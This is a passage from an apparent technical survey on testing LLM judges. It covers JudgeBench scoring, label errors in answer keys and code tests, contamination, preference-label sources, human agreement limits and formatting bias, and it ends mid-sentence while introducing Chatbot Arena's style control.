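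Tan and colleagues conclude that almost all the fine-tuned judges did significantly worse than random guessing. That is true if guessing scores 50%, but an inconsistent judge would score less than that by chance. JudgeLM-7B, for example, scored 25.1% and was inconsistent on 59.7% of pairs. Ignoring ties, a judge that inconsistent would score about 20% by chance, so JudgeLM-7B seems to have had a little ability but been severely inconsistent. Likewise, GPT-4o's 50.9% with the simplest prompt would be chance level only if it never reversed a verdict.

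### Comparing judges with reward models

A reward model is trained to give a single answer a numerical score, and developers mostly use it in reinforcement learning. It compares two answers by scoring each separately and picking the one with the higher score. The order of the answers makes no difference, so its chance level stays at 50% and the two-order rule does not lower its accuracy.

For a pairwise judge that never calls a tie, the cost is easy to calculate. A reversed pair adds half a point to the accuracy averaged over both orders, *m*, and nothing to the JudgeBench score, *s*. So

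*s* = *m* − *f*/2.

The developer Skywork trained both a judge and a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, and on a single viewing the two were about equally good at finding the right answer. In Tan and colleagues' results, the judge scored 53.4% and the reward model 62.3%. But the judge never called a tie, and it reversed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. It was right in one of the two orders on each of those pairs, so adding half of them to its score gives an accuracy of about 62.9% averaged over both orders.

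The two-order rule is still fair, since inconsistency is a real defect. The relevant measure is *m* for someone who runs a judge once per pair, and *s* for someone who needs verdicts that hold when the answer order is swapped. It helps to report consistency separately, as *JudgePanel* (2026) does.

Later papers often use JudgeBench's pairs without its scoring rule. For example, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) puts chance at 50%, and a baseline that always picks the first answer also scores 50%. On JudgeBench's pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 76.4% and a judge of the same size scored 61.1%. Across the study's preference benchmarks, the judge reversed 21.9% of its verdicts and the reward model reversed 0.2%. If those rates also held on JudgeBench, the original rule would give the reward model about 76% and the judge about 50%, so the change in scoring alone would widen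 the gap from 15 points to 26.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the version of JudgeBench published in 2025, GPT-4o scored 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, both with the Arena-Hard prompt. Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high, the best result in the paper. More effort raised its score by 20 points on reasoning questions but by less than 5 on knowledge questions, probably because reasoning longer doesn't supply a missing fact.

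Tan and colleagues also checked whether their set was large enough to rank judges. When they enlarged the knowledge set from 154 to 770 pairs, GPT-4o's score on it fell from 50.7% to 46.5%, but the ranking of the six models they tested stayed the same.

By autumn 2026, the best judges were getting over 90% of the GPT-4o pairs right. Li and colleagues report 93.1% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Subramanian reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking. Neither study used the original rule. Li and colleagues showed each pair in one random order. Subramanian averaged each judge's probabilities over the two orders and took the likelier answer, so a pair with opposite verdicts could still count as correct.

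Subramanian also gives the share of verdicts that changed after a swap, which allows a rough estimate of the score under the original rule. If averaging settled half of those pairs correctly, that score would be the published score minus half the share of changed verdicts.

| Judge | Published score | Verdicts reversed | Estimate under the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with thinking | 94.7% | 2.6% | 93% |
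| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 1.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 9.7% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 29.3% | 55% |

The rule has little effect on the top two judges but a large effect on Haiku. Haiku scored 70.1% and GPT-4o scored 56.6%, but under the same rule the two would be about level. Even that comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4o wrote its own solution before judging, while Haiku had to give its verdict without any reasoning.

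Some published scores also cover fewer pairs. On a smaller subset of JudgeBench, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 88.3% for its own judge and 87.4% for a model about nine times as large.

The benchmark is nearly saturated for the best judges of 2026, although Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench*, a database entry with results for 19 judges, lists it as not saturated. Opus 5.5 missed only about 19 of the 350 pairs, and with a 95% margin of about 2 points either way, the test can hardly distinguish it from GPT-6 Astra. The test is still useful for weaker judges. Reward models, which had matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025, also have room to improve. An 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork's second generation reached 71.1% in Li and colleagues' test, where chance was 50% for every judge.

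### How LLMBar differs

LLMBar, an earlier benchmark of 419 answer pairs, tests the first criterion in the ordering instead of the second. Its labels record which answer follows the instruction. Tan and colleagues give the example of a request to make "A salesman is giving a presentation" gender-neutral. "A salesperson is giving a presentation" does what the user asked, while "A salesperson is conducting a slideshow" also rewords the rest of the sentence. A careful reader can see the difference without solving a problem. In LLMBar's adversarial part, some of the worse answers respond to a similar but different instruction.

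Under the two-order rule, GPT-4o scored 91.0% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, 70.7% on the adversarial ones and 56.6% on JudgeBench. For the best judges of 2026, JudgeBench is no longer the harder test. In Subramanian's results, Opus 5.5 scored 91.4% on LLMBar and 94.7% on JudgeBench. Reasoning seems to explain much of the change, since it added 8.7 points to GPT-5.6's score on JudgeBench but only 1.8 on LLMBar. Subramanian also told the judges to rank correctness above instruction-following, which may have lowered their scores on LLMBar, where the labels depend on instruction-following.

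## What can distort a test built on verifiable answers?

JudgeBench takes its labels from answer keys and code tests, and both contain errors. Even a correct label covers only an answer's final result. It also doesn't show whether the judge had seen the question before, or whether the judge finds a pair of answers hard to compare because it wrote them.

### Errors in answer keys

JudgeBench's knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, whose developers tried to remove errors in two rounds of expert review. In the second, language models picked out suspicious questions and annotators checked them (*MMLU-Pro*, 2024). Some errors seem to have survived. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched seven benchmarks for wrong labels by looking at which of 114 models agreed with each label. On a sound question, stronger models should agree with the label more often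 than weaker ones, so a label is suspect when they agree with it less often.

The method borrows a formula from the theory of school tests. The probability that a model of ability *θ* agrees with the label is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models agree with probability *c* and the strongest with probability *d*. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flagged it if the second version fitted better. The JudgeBench results were:

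| Category | Pairs analyzed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97 | 14 (14%) |
| Reasoning | 66 | 3 (5%) |
| Mathematics | 41 | 3 (7%) |
| Coding | 37 | 1 (3%) |

Some of these flags are probably false alarms. GPT-5.4 reviewed the flagged items from all seven benchmarks and found that 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer. Strong models can also choose the same plausible wrong answer. The method flagged 4% of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose labels Land and Bikel assumed to be correct. The rates for reasoning and coding are similarly low, so they are weak evidence of bad labels. The 14% rate for knowledge is stronger evidence, and Land and Bikel name errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key as one source of wrong labels in later benchmarks.

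A human review suggests that disputed labels in JudgeBench more often reflect ambiguous questions than mistakes. Li and colleagues had people examine 15 pairs on which both of their judges disagreed with the label. The reviewers confirmed the label in four cases and sided with the judges in one. They could not settle the other ten, six of them because both answers were acceptable. Ambiguous questions may be common in JudgeBench because its filter keeps questions on which a model's answers vary, and a model can easily alternate between two defensible answers. Since the best judges miss very few pairs, a few ambiguous ones could decide their ranking.

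Audits in other fields have also found high error rates, though they often focus on questions that are likely to have errors. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every objection. Objections to 125 questions (20%) survived. But 552 of the 612 were chosen because the leading models disagreed on them or all twelve models had missed them, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and hardly changed the ranking. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, FutureHouse found wrong or misleading answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.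 Experts had spent only a few minutes reviewing each question for the benchmark.

One remedy is to drop the hardest pairs. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for judges, does this after its authors checked 120 pairs by hand and found the wrong and ambiguous labels concentrated among the hardest. The drawback is serious, because hard pairs are also the best for telling strong judges apart. Rechecking the suspicious pairs by hand takes longer but keeps the good ones.

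### Right answers in the wrong format

An automatic grader can also reject a right answer because of how a model wrote it. This can be a bigger problem than errors in the answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as graded by the evaluation framework HELM. About 30 were invalid: roughly 28 had grading problems, and only one had a wrong key.

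Tan and colleagues removed most such cases by having GPT-4o-mini check the answers a second time. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the program on 0.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the knowledge questions and 2.3% of GPT-4o's, so Claude apparently made fewer format errors. But Land and Bikel found a case that remained in JudgeBench. On a question about two points on a circle, both answers reached the correct option, 16, and neither repeated that option's letter exactly five times as instructed, yet one of them is labeled wrong.

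An error in the answer key can reverse a label, so that the judge loses a point for choosing the better answer. A format error, by contrast, usually mislabels one of two correct answers as wrong. The judge then has no mistake to find, and a small cue may decide its verdict.

### Errors in code tests

A program counts as correct if it passes every test, so weak tests let wrong programs through. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

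*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found far fewer errors in a similar check, with LeetCode rejecting only 4 of 216 programs (1.9%). Those programs were repairs of existing code, so most of each program was probably already right. JudgeBench's programs are full solutions, which makes the higher figures more relevant, but nobody seems to have measured the error rate for its 42 coding pairs. Land and Bikel's low count of suspicious labels doesn't show that this rate is low, because their method looks for labels that strong models reject, and strong models may not reject a label when both programs are wrong.

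The official tests of programming contests also miss some wrong programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20,375 programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. They gave AI agents a problem statement and one correct solution and had them write inputs that might break a wrong program. A program counted as wrong only if its output differed from the consensus of independently written solutions on an input that the problem allowed. One agent exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and five agents together exposed at least 906 (4.4%). Without the check that inputs were allowed, another 1,094 programs would have looked wrong only because they failed on illegal inputs.

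Adding more random tests helps less than one might expect, because similar tests catch the same mistakes. Ma and colleagues express this as an effective number of tests,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the actual number and *ρ* is the average correlation between tests. If each test catches a given wrong program with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is roughly 1 − (1 − *p*) to the power *n*ₑ. With *p* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.05, ten tests catch about 52% of wrong programs and 100 tests catch 83%. Even an unlimited number would catch only 88%, since *n*ₑ never exceeds 1/*ρ* = 20. Better coverage requires tests that look for different mistakes.

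Stricter tests can make the opposite error and reject correct programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. But on 134 of 257 problems, the new tests also rejected some solutions believed to be correct. *CodeAssay* (2026) repaired both kinds of error in its own benchmark and regraded 1,890 programs. Of these, 83 changed from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, although 9% of the labels had changed. A stable pass rate is therefore poor evidence that individual labels are correct, and a test for judges depends on those labels.

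Error rates are highest for tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, for example because the tests check for details that the instructions never mention. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. Contest problems should have fewer such errors, since their statements usually specify the required output exactly. The risk would grow if researchers built judge pairs from project code, because the original developers wrote those tests to check one particular change.

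### Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

A correct label can still be a poor guide to which answer is better, because the label depends only on the final result while the judge reads the whole answer. Suppose a problem asks for |*x*| when 2*x* − 3 = 7. One answer has a sign error that gives *x* = −5, but its final result, |*x*| = 5, is correct. The other has the correct working, but a typo makes its final result 15. A judge that prefers the second answer is marked wrong, though a teacher might well prefer it too.

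*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls mistakes like the sign error outcome irrelevance, because they don't affect the result. Other answers apply a rule where it doesn't hold, or use an invalid method that happens to give the right number. In a "miracle step", the correct answer appears without a derivation after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

Correct answers with unsound reasoning can be common on hard problems. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human reviewers read the solutions to 146 olympiad-type problems. The final answer was correct in 117 cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 49.6% of those. On one group of 31 problems, models gave 13 correct answers, none with sound reasoning. These rates come from competition mathematics and models trained on final results alone, so they may not carry over to JudgeBench.

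Multiple-choice questions can also be answered correctly by luck. Five random guesses among ten options include both a right and a wrong answer 41% of the time. So a question that the model can't answer often passes JudgeBench's filter, and the answer labeled right is then a guess with an invented justification. Models seldom guess completely at random, but the filter is more likely to keep questions on which they nearly do.

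In a bias test, the bias sensitivity rate gives some protection because it excludes pairs on which the judge disagreed with the label before the cue was added. It doesn't help when the judge narrowly preferred a response that reached the right result through bad reasoning. A cue can easily change such a verdict, and the judge may have good reasons to be undecided.

Researchers could tell the judge that only the final result counts. The label would then match the task, but the test would measure how well the judge solves problems and would no longer resemble ordinary judging. Checking the reasoning against a rubric, as *Curing Miracle Steps* proposes for training, keeps the task realistic. But applying a rubric at scale usually requires an LLM judge, which brings back the biases that the answer key was meant to avoid. For a set as small as JudgeBench, it seems better to have people check a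 few hundred right answers once.

### Contamination

Contamination means a model was trained on the test material. The judge may have memorized the question and its answer, or the pair of answers and its label. In both cases it can pick the right answer without examining the arguments, so a fake citation on the wrong answer has little effect. The judge then looks resistant to fake citations, although it might be swayed by one on a new question.

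Suppose a judge has memorized 40 of 100 pairs and gets all of them right. It also gets 40 of the other 60 right. A cue makes it switch its answer on 10 of those 40, but on none of the memorized pairs. Its bias sensitivity rate is 10/40 = 25% on the pairs it hadn't memorized but 10/80 = 12.5% over all the pairs, so memorization halves the measured rate.

Wrong labels can help detect whether a judge has memorized a benchmark. A judge that works out the answer should tend to disagree with a wrong label, while a judge that memorized the label will agree with it. In Land and Bikel's data, a reward model from Skywork's second generation agreed with 78% of the suspicious labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. The model may have seen benchmark pairs in training, since it learned from 40 million pairs drawn from public preference data, or its developers may have tuned it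 to such benchmarks without using the test pairs. Land and Bikel could not distinguish the two because the training set is not public. The result covers several benchmarks together, so it doesn't show that JudgeBench leaked, but the same generation's score of 71.1% on JudgeBench should be treated with some caution.

Tan and colleagues suspected contamination in an older benchmark, RewardBench. The best models reached 97% on its reasoning questions, and developers often train reward models on one of the datasets those questions come from. Recent questions from LiveBench and LiveCodeBench protected JudgeBench from contamination at first. But its pairs are public and fixed, and developers trained the judges of late 2026 long after the pairs came out.

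The cleanest remedy for memorization is to build new pairs from questions published after the judge's training data ends. Researchers can rerun the JudgeBench procedure on these questions, which mainly takes computing time. Xie and colleagues applied a date rule like this in part of their study, using 41 programming problems from contests held between March and June 2026. Comparing a cue's effect on old and new questions of similar difficulty would also show how much of the effect memorization had hidden. If the effect is equally small on both, the likely reason is that the judge can solve the problems.

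### When the judge wrote both answers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the JudgeBench pairs that GPT-4o wrote but 44.8% on the pairs it wrote itself. The drop comes mainly from how JudgeBench selects questions. Self-preference can't explain it, because Claude wrote both answers in each of those pairs.

Two equally capable models, A and B, might each know the answers to 80% of all questions and guess on the rest, with no relation between what A knows and what B knows. The filter for A's pairs keeps only questions on which A's answers vary, so it removes every question A knows. When A judges the remaining pairs, it has to guess every time and averages 50%. B knows 80% of these questions and guesses on the others, so it averages 80% + 10% = 90%. On pairs that B wrote, A averages 90% and B averages 50%. The gap disappears if both models know exactly the same things, because both filters then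 remove the same questions.

This explanation assumes that a model which can't solve a problem also struggles to judge answers to it. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve JudgeBench's questions. Three of them scored within about two points of their judging accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the answer pairs correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored seven points higher at judging than at solving. The scores match less closely within categories. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly.

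Claude's score also dropped because its pairs are harder for every judge. Claude answered more consistently than GPT-4o, so only 233 of the 1,400 knowledge questions passed its filter, compared with 347 for GPT-4o. The three judges that wrote neither set, Claude 3 Haiku and two Llama models, scored between 1 and 7 points lower on Claude's pairs. Claude scored 19.5 points lower, which leaves at least 12 points for the effect of judging its own pairs. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. This small drop probably combines two opposite effects, since Claude's pairs are harder but their questions weren't chosen for GPT-4o's inconsistency.

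The same selection can distort a comparison of biases. A judge faces more close calls on pairs it wrote, and cues change close calls more easily, so it may look more biased than another judge with the same bias. Judges from the generator's family may share some of its weaknesses. Researchers can avoid the problem by taking the pairs from a model that is not among the judges. If they need to include the generator as a judge, they can use several generators and report each judge's results on its own pairs separately.

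### Pairs with two right or two wrong answers

JudgeBench keeps only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, two independent attempts give such a pair with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Both attempts are right with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)².

| Chance of a right answer | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
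|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 95% | 90% | 10% | 0.3% |

As models improve, most comparisons on factual questions are therefore between two right answers, and JudgeBench contains none of these except by accident.

A preference for style should show most clearly when both answers are correct. If one answer is wrong, a capable judge will usually reject it, even if the judge slightly favors long answers or confident wording. If both are right, the judge can't choose between them on correctness, so even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict. A judge could therefore look almost unbiased on JudgeBench and still pick the padded answer in most pairs where both answers are correct.

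Researchers leave out pairs of correct answers because the answer key can't rank them. By Tan and colleagues' criteria, style should decide between two correct answers, so a preference for the clearer one is legitimate. A preference for an answer with a made-up citation is not, because the citation adds nothing to the answer. To test for this bias, researchers could add a made-up citation to one randomly chosen answer in each pair. An unbiased judge would pick the answer with the citation about half the time, whichever answers were better. If a judge picked it in 65 of 100 pairs, the citation would probably be the reason, because chance alone produces a result at least that high less than 1% of the time. Researchers could still use the answer key to confirm that both answers are right. The same design works for pairs of wrong answers, where a judge has no correct result to favor.

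## What do preference labels record, and what distorts them?

When an answer key can't rank two answers, researchers need preference labels, which they often take from datasets built to train models. Each entry has a question, an answer marked "chosen" and an answer marked "rejected". The format is the same whether a person voted for the chosen answer or nobody compared the two.

### Where the labels come from

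| Source of the label | What "better" means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The person who asked the question voted for this answer | Chatbot Arena |
| Recruited annotators | Someone following instructions chose this answer or scored it higher | MT-Bench, HelpSteer |
| Another model | A model scored this answer higher | UltraFeedback |
| Authorship | A model assumed to be stronger wrote this answer | Orca-DPO |

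On Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question, vote for the answer they prefer, and see the models' names only after voting. The questions are ones people really wanted to ask, but a voter may not have read both answers carefully or noticed a false claim. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which collected 6,858 Arena votes on pairs of websites built by AI agents, kept only votes from users who spent between one and ten minutes with the sites. It also dropped ties and nearly identical pairs.

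A preference vote can reflect more than the pair of answers it labels. Arena users rate whole conversations with two models, and these diverge after the first answer. For this reason, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study of how to train models on preferences, discarded every Arena conversation with more than one turn.

Recruited annotators work under instructions, so researchers know more about what they were asked to do. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each judged at least 20 questions. HelpSteer's annotators instead scored each answer on several qualities, and users of the data have to turn those scores into a label. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* averaged all the scores except verbosity and marked the answer with the higher average as chosen. Applying a different formula to the same scores could reverse some labels.

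GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, which covers over 60,000 prompts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls these scores inconsistent because the chosen and rejected answers sometimes have the same score. Datasets for training and testing judges often have labels from models too. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) lists JudgeLM-100K and Prometheus as labeled by GPT-4, and PandaLM by GPT-3.5 Turbo and people. A judge's accuracy on GPT-4's labels measures how often it agrees with GPT-4, including any biases GPT-4 had.

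Some preference labels record which answer is correct rather than which one someone preferred. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* made preference pairs from a mathematics dataset by marking a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.

### Four datasets common in bias studies

Several bias studies take their preference pairs from Orca-DPO, Truthy-DPO, Py-DPO and Emerton-DPO. DPO stands for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on chosen and rejected answers. Ye and colleagues took 100 pairs from each set and 100 from a role-play set, kept 439 after filtering, and described the questions as derived from actual user feedback. *Chain-of-Models* (2026), which tested ways to make judges more robust, describes the labels in the first four sets as human preferences.

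The preference labels in Orca-DPO record which model wrote each answer. According to the blog post *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face*, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and Llama 70B Chat the rejected ones. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, names GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo as the source of the chosen answers and notes that these are simply assumed to be better in every case.

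Argilla checked this assumption by having GPT-4 Turbo rate both answers in all 12,859 pairs, in shuffled order. It scored the rejected answer higher in about 2,000 pairs and scored the two equally in about 4,000. It agreed with the label in the remaining 53% or so. If it had been forced to break the ties and had picked the preferred answer in half of them, it would have agreed with about 69% of the labels.

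GPT-4 Turbo can be wrong too, but it is closely related to the models that wrote the chosen answers, so self-preference would probably have made it agree with the labels more often. Argilla also reports that a model trained on the 5,922 pairs left after cleaning did better than one trained on the full set. This is weaker evidence that the original labels were bad, because the cleaning also removed pairs in which even the better answer scored below 8.

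*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) divides training datasets into human-labeled and AI-labeled groups. Orca-DPO doesn't fit neatly into either, because no human or model had to compare the answers to produce its labels.

The bias studies are less clear about where the other three sets' labels came from. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) and *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) describe the four sets in identical words. Truthy-DPO contains pairs "evaluated for factual accuracy" and Py-DPO contains programs "with varying quality", but the descriptions leave out who evaluated them. Both papers call Emerton-DPO human-annotated. Ye and colleagues list it as Emerton-DPO-Pairs-Judge, which suggests that a model may have judged the pairs, though a name is weak evidence. These descriptions are not enough to treat the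 three sets' labels as human votes.

The mistake matters little for the robustness rates that Ye and colleagues mostly report, but it matters for *Chain-of-Models*, which reports accuracy after injection. On Orca-DPO, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the OpenAI model's answer, so a judge could score well just by favoring that model's style. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which combines 50,013 pairs from 17 sources, uses the more careful term "reference-label accuracy" because its labels come from people, models and benchmarks.

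Labels based on authorship can also be wrong when the weaker model answers well. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) built pairs by marking a prepared answer as chosen and an answer from the model in training as rejected. In one pair, both answers correctly describe a character as the last man on Earth, lonely among the city's empty monuments. The rejected answer differs only in style, so the method reverses the label. Developers can often tolerate some bad labels in a training set, but in a test each one counts against a judge that chose sensibly.

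### How often do people agree?

Human votes are also an uncertain standard, because people disagree. Zheng and colleagues found these rates of agreement on the first questions of MT-Bench.

| | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 therefore agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues took this to mean that GPT-4 tends to agree with the majority. Leaving out ties may also have raised its agreement rate. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties, so leaving them out removed many of the pairs on which its judgments were unstable.

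Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when their win rates were very different.

When a person disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Labels collected after people have seen a judge's reasoning would therefore make that judge look better.

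More recent judges have not improved much on GPT-4's result. In *Judging the Judges*, five models available in 2025 matched between 58% and 66% of human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs, with ties included. The best result, 71.0%, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash when it scored the answers against a rubric, reasoned step by step and judged each pair in both orders.

Matching 71% of labels is less impressive than it sounds, because some matches happen by chance. Given how often Flash and the human labels each chose the first answer, the second answer or a tie, they would have agreed on about 36% of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, gives the share of the remaining distance that the judge covered:

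*κ* = (0.71 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.55.

Ties explain part of the gap. People called a tie in 97 of the 400 pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 12 with the simplest prompt. With so few ties, it could have matched at most 315 of the labels, or 79%.

### The highest score a judge can reach

Disagreement among people limits how well any judge can score. Suppose a share *q* of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair. A judge that always picks that answer matches a randomly chosen person's vote with probability *q*. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability

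*h* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If the share of people who choose the majority answer, *q*, is the same on every pair, the 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench means that *q* is about 89%, which is also the highest expected score for a judge. But two people would also agree 81% of the time if people were unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the other 38%. The best judge would then match all the votes on the unanimous pairs and half of the rest, for a score of 81%. In general, if two people agree at rate *h*, the highest expected score lies between *h* and (1 + √(2*h* − 1))/2.

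GPT-4's 85% in 2023 was therefore at or near the limit. Only label errors limit scores on JudgeBench, so judges can score higher there. A score of 95% against single human votes on MT-Bench would be suspicious and could mean that the judge had memorized the labels.

Votes against the majority have the same effect as the wrong labels discussed earlier. If they occur at random and *q* is 89%, they reduce the measured drop in accuracy by about a fifth.

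*Codifying the Judge* deals with this by dropping ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, because accuracy on those pairs reflects noise in the labels more than the judge's quality. This raises the ceiling, but it also removes many of the close comparisons, where a cue could most easily change the judge's verdict. Collecting more votes per pair instead would keep those comparisons. With *q* at 89%, a majority of five votes picks the popular answer about 99% of the time. More votes don't help when people are evenly split, because there is no majority to find.

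### When people share the judge's taste

The more serious problem arises when people and judges favor the same irrelevant features, as with the longer Hawaii post. Suppose 100 pairs contain equally good answers, one plain and one with headings and bold text, and people vote for the formatted answer in 80 of them. A judge that always picks the formatted answer matches 80 labels, while one that ignores formatting and picks at random matches about 50. The judge without the formatting bias therefore scores about 30 points lower.

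Injecting a cue makes preference labels harder to interpret, because people voted on the original answers. If an answer is made longer and the judge switches to it, the label can't show whether people would switch too.

Even if people would make the same choice as the judge, it isn't clear that the judge is right. One view is that style is part of quality. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a correct answer is of little use if nobody can read it. On this view, a judge that ignored formatting would be a poor guide to what users need.

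The opposing view is that voters can favor style over correctness. A model can easily add headings and a confident tone, but a reader may need several minutes to check a fact. If voters reward appearance, training on their votes will produce answers that look better without being more accurate.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues fits both views. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score, graded by GPT-4, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on the knowledge test MMLU rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 and probably people prefer, without adding much knowledge. But the original LLaMA had not been trained to hold conversations and often gave repetitive or useless replies. Much of the gain may therefore have been a real improvement in its replies.

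The two views differ on whether a feature helps people use an answer or only makes them choose it, and votes can't show which is true. Researchers could find out by randomly giving people the plain or the formatted version and testing what they understood or whether they completed the task. If formatted answers won votes but didn't help readers, it would be fair to call the preference a bias in people as well as in judges.

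### Showing people and judges the same pairs

A simpler check is to ask people and judges to compare the same altered pairs. In *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik did this for formatting, using 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction-following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Since the content was the same, the expected verdict was a tie.

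The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain prose version. It runs from −1 to 1, and a judge with no preference scores 0. If a judge never calls a tie, a score of 0.76 means it picks markdown 88% of the time.

Soumik also tested the effect of length, using answers that averaged 64 words and expanded versions that averaged 178 words but added no new facts. Sixteen of the 50 "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals, so the score counts verdicts in favor of the longer answer, whichever version that was.

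| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

When the answers were identical, no judge favored a position by more than 0.04, so formatting mattered far more than position. These models are old, and the figures may not apply to judges in late 2026.

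Two annotators compared 30 of the pairs to test whether people also prefer markdown. They preferred the markdown version in 57% of their verdicts. Four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o preferred it in 53%. Soumik concludes that most of the judges are biased toward markdown and are not just responding to an advantage that people also see.

The human evidence is limited, though. It comes from only 60 verdicts by two annotators, one of whom was Soumik himself. Even if all the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval around 57% runs from about 44% to 69%. The judge at 97% clearly differs from these two people, but the judge at 73% may not. The annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, about what guessing would produce, so a single person's vote on pairs like these is almost useless as a label.

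The study also shows how careless voting can enter the data. A third volunteer picked the first response in all 30 pairs. Soumik excluded these votes, which split almost evenly between markdown and prose because he had shuffled the positions. Nobody could have spotted this pattern in a large collection with only one or two votes per person.

The judges' preference for markdown may be partly reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred markdown for mathematics, but their scores fell to 0.25 and 0 for creative writing. Headings and lists are more useful in a technical explanation than in a story, so these judges may have been responding partly to readability. The annotators compared too few pairs to show whether people's preferences follow the same pattern.

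Soumik's results also show that a judge can agree more with human labels without becoming less biased. The prompt with a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and both answer orders raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but the model's preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

### Correcting votes for style

Chatbot Arena tries to separate style from other qualities with a statistical correction called style control. Leaderboards of this kind commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and estimates the probability that A beats B as

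*P* = σ(*a* − *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the two strengths and σ is again the S-shaped curve. Style control adds a term for the difference in style:

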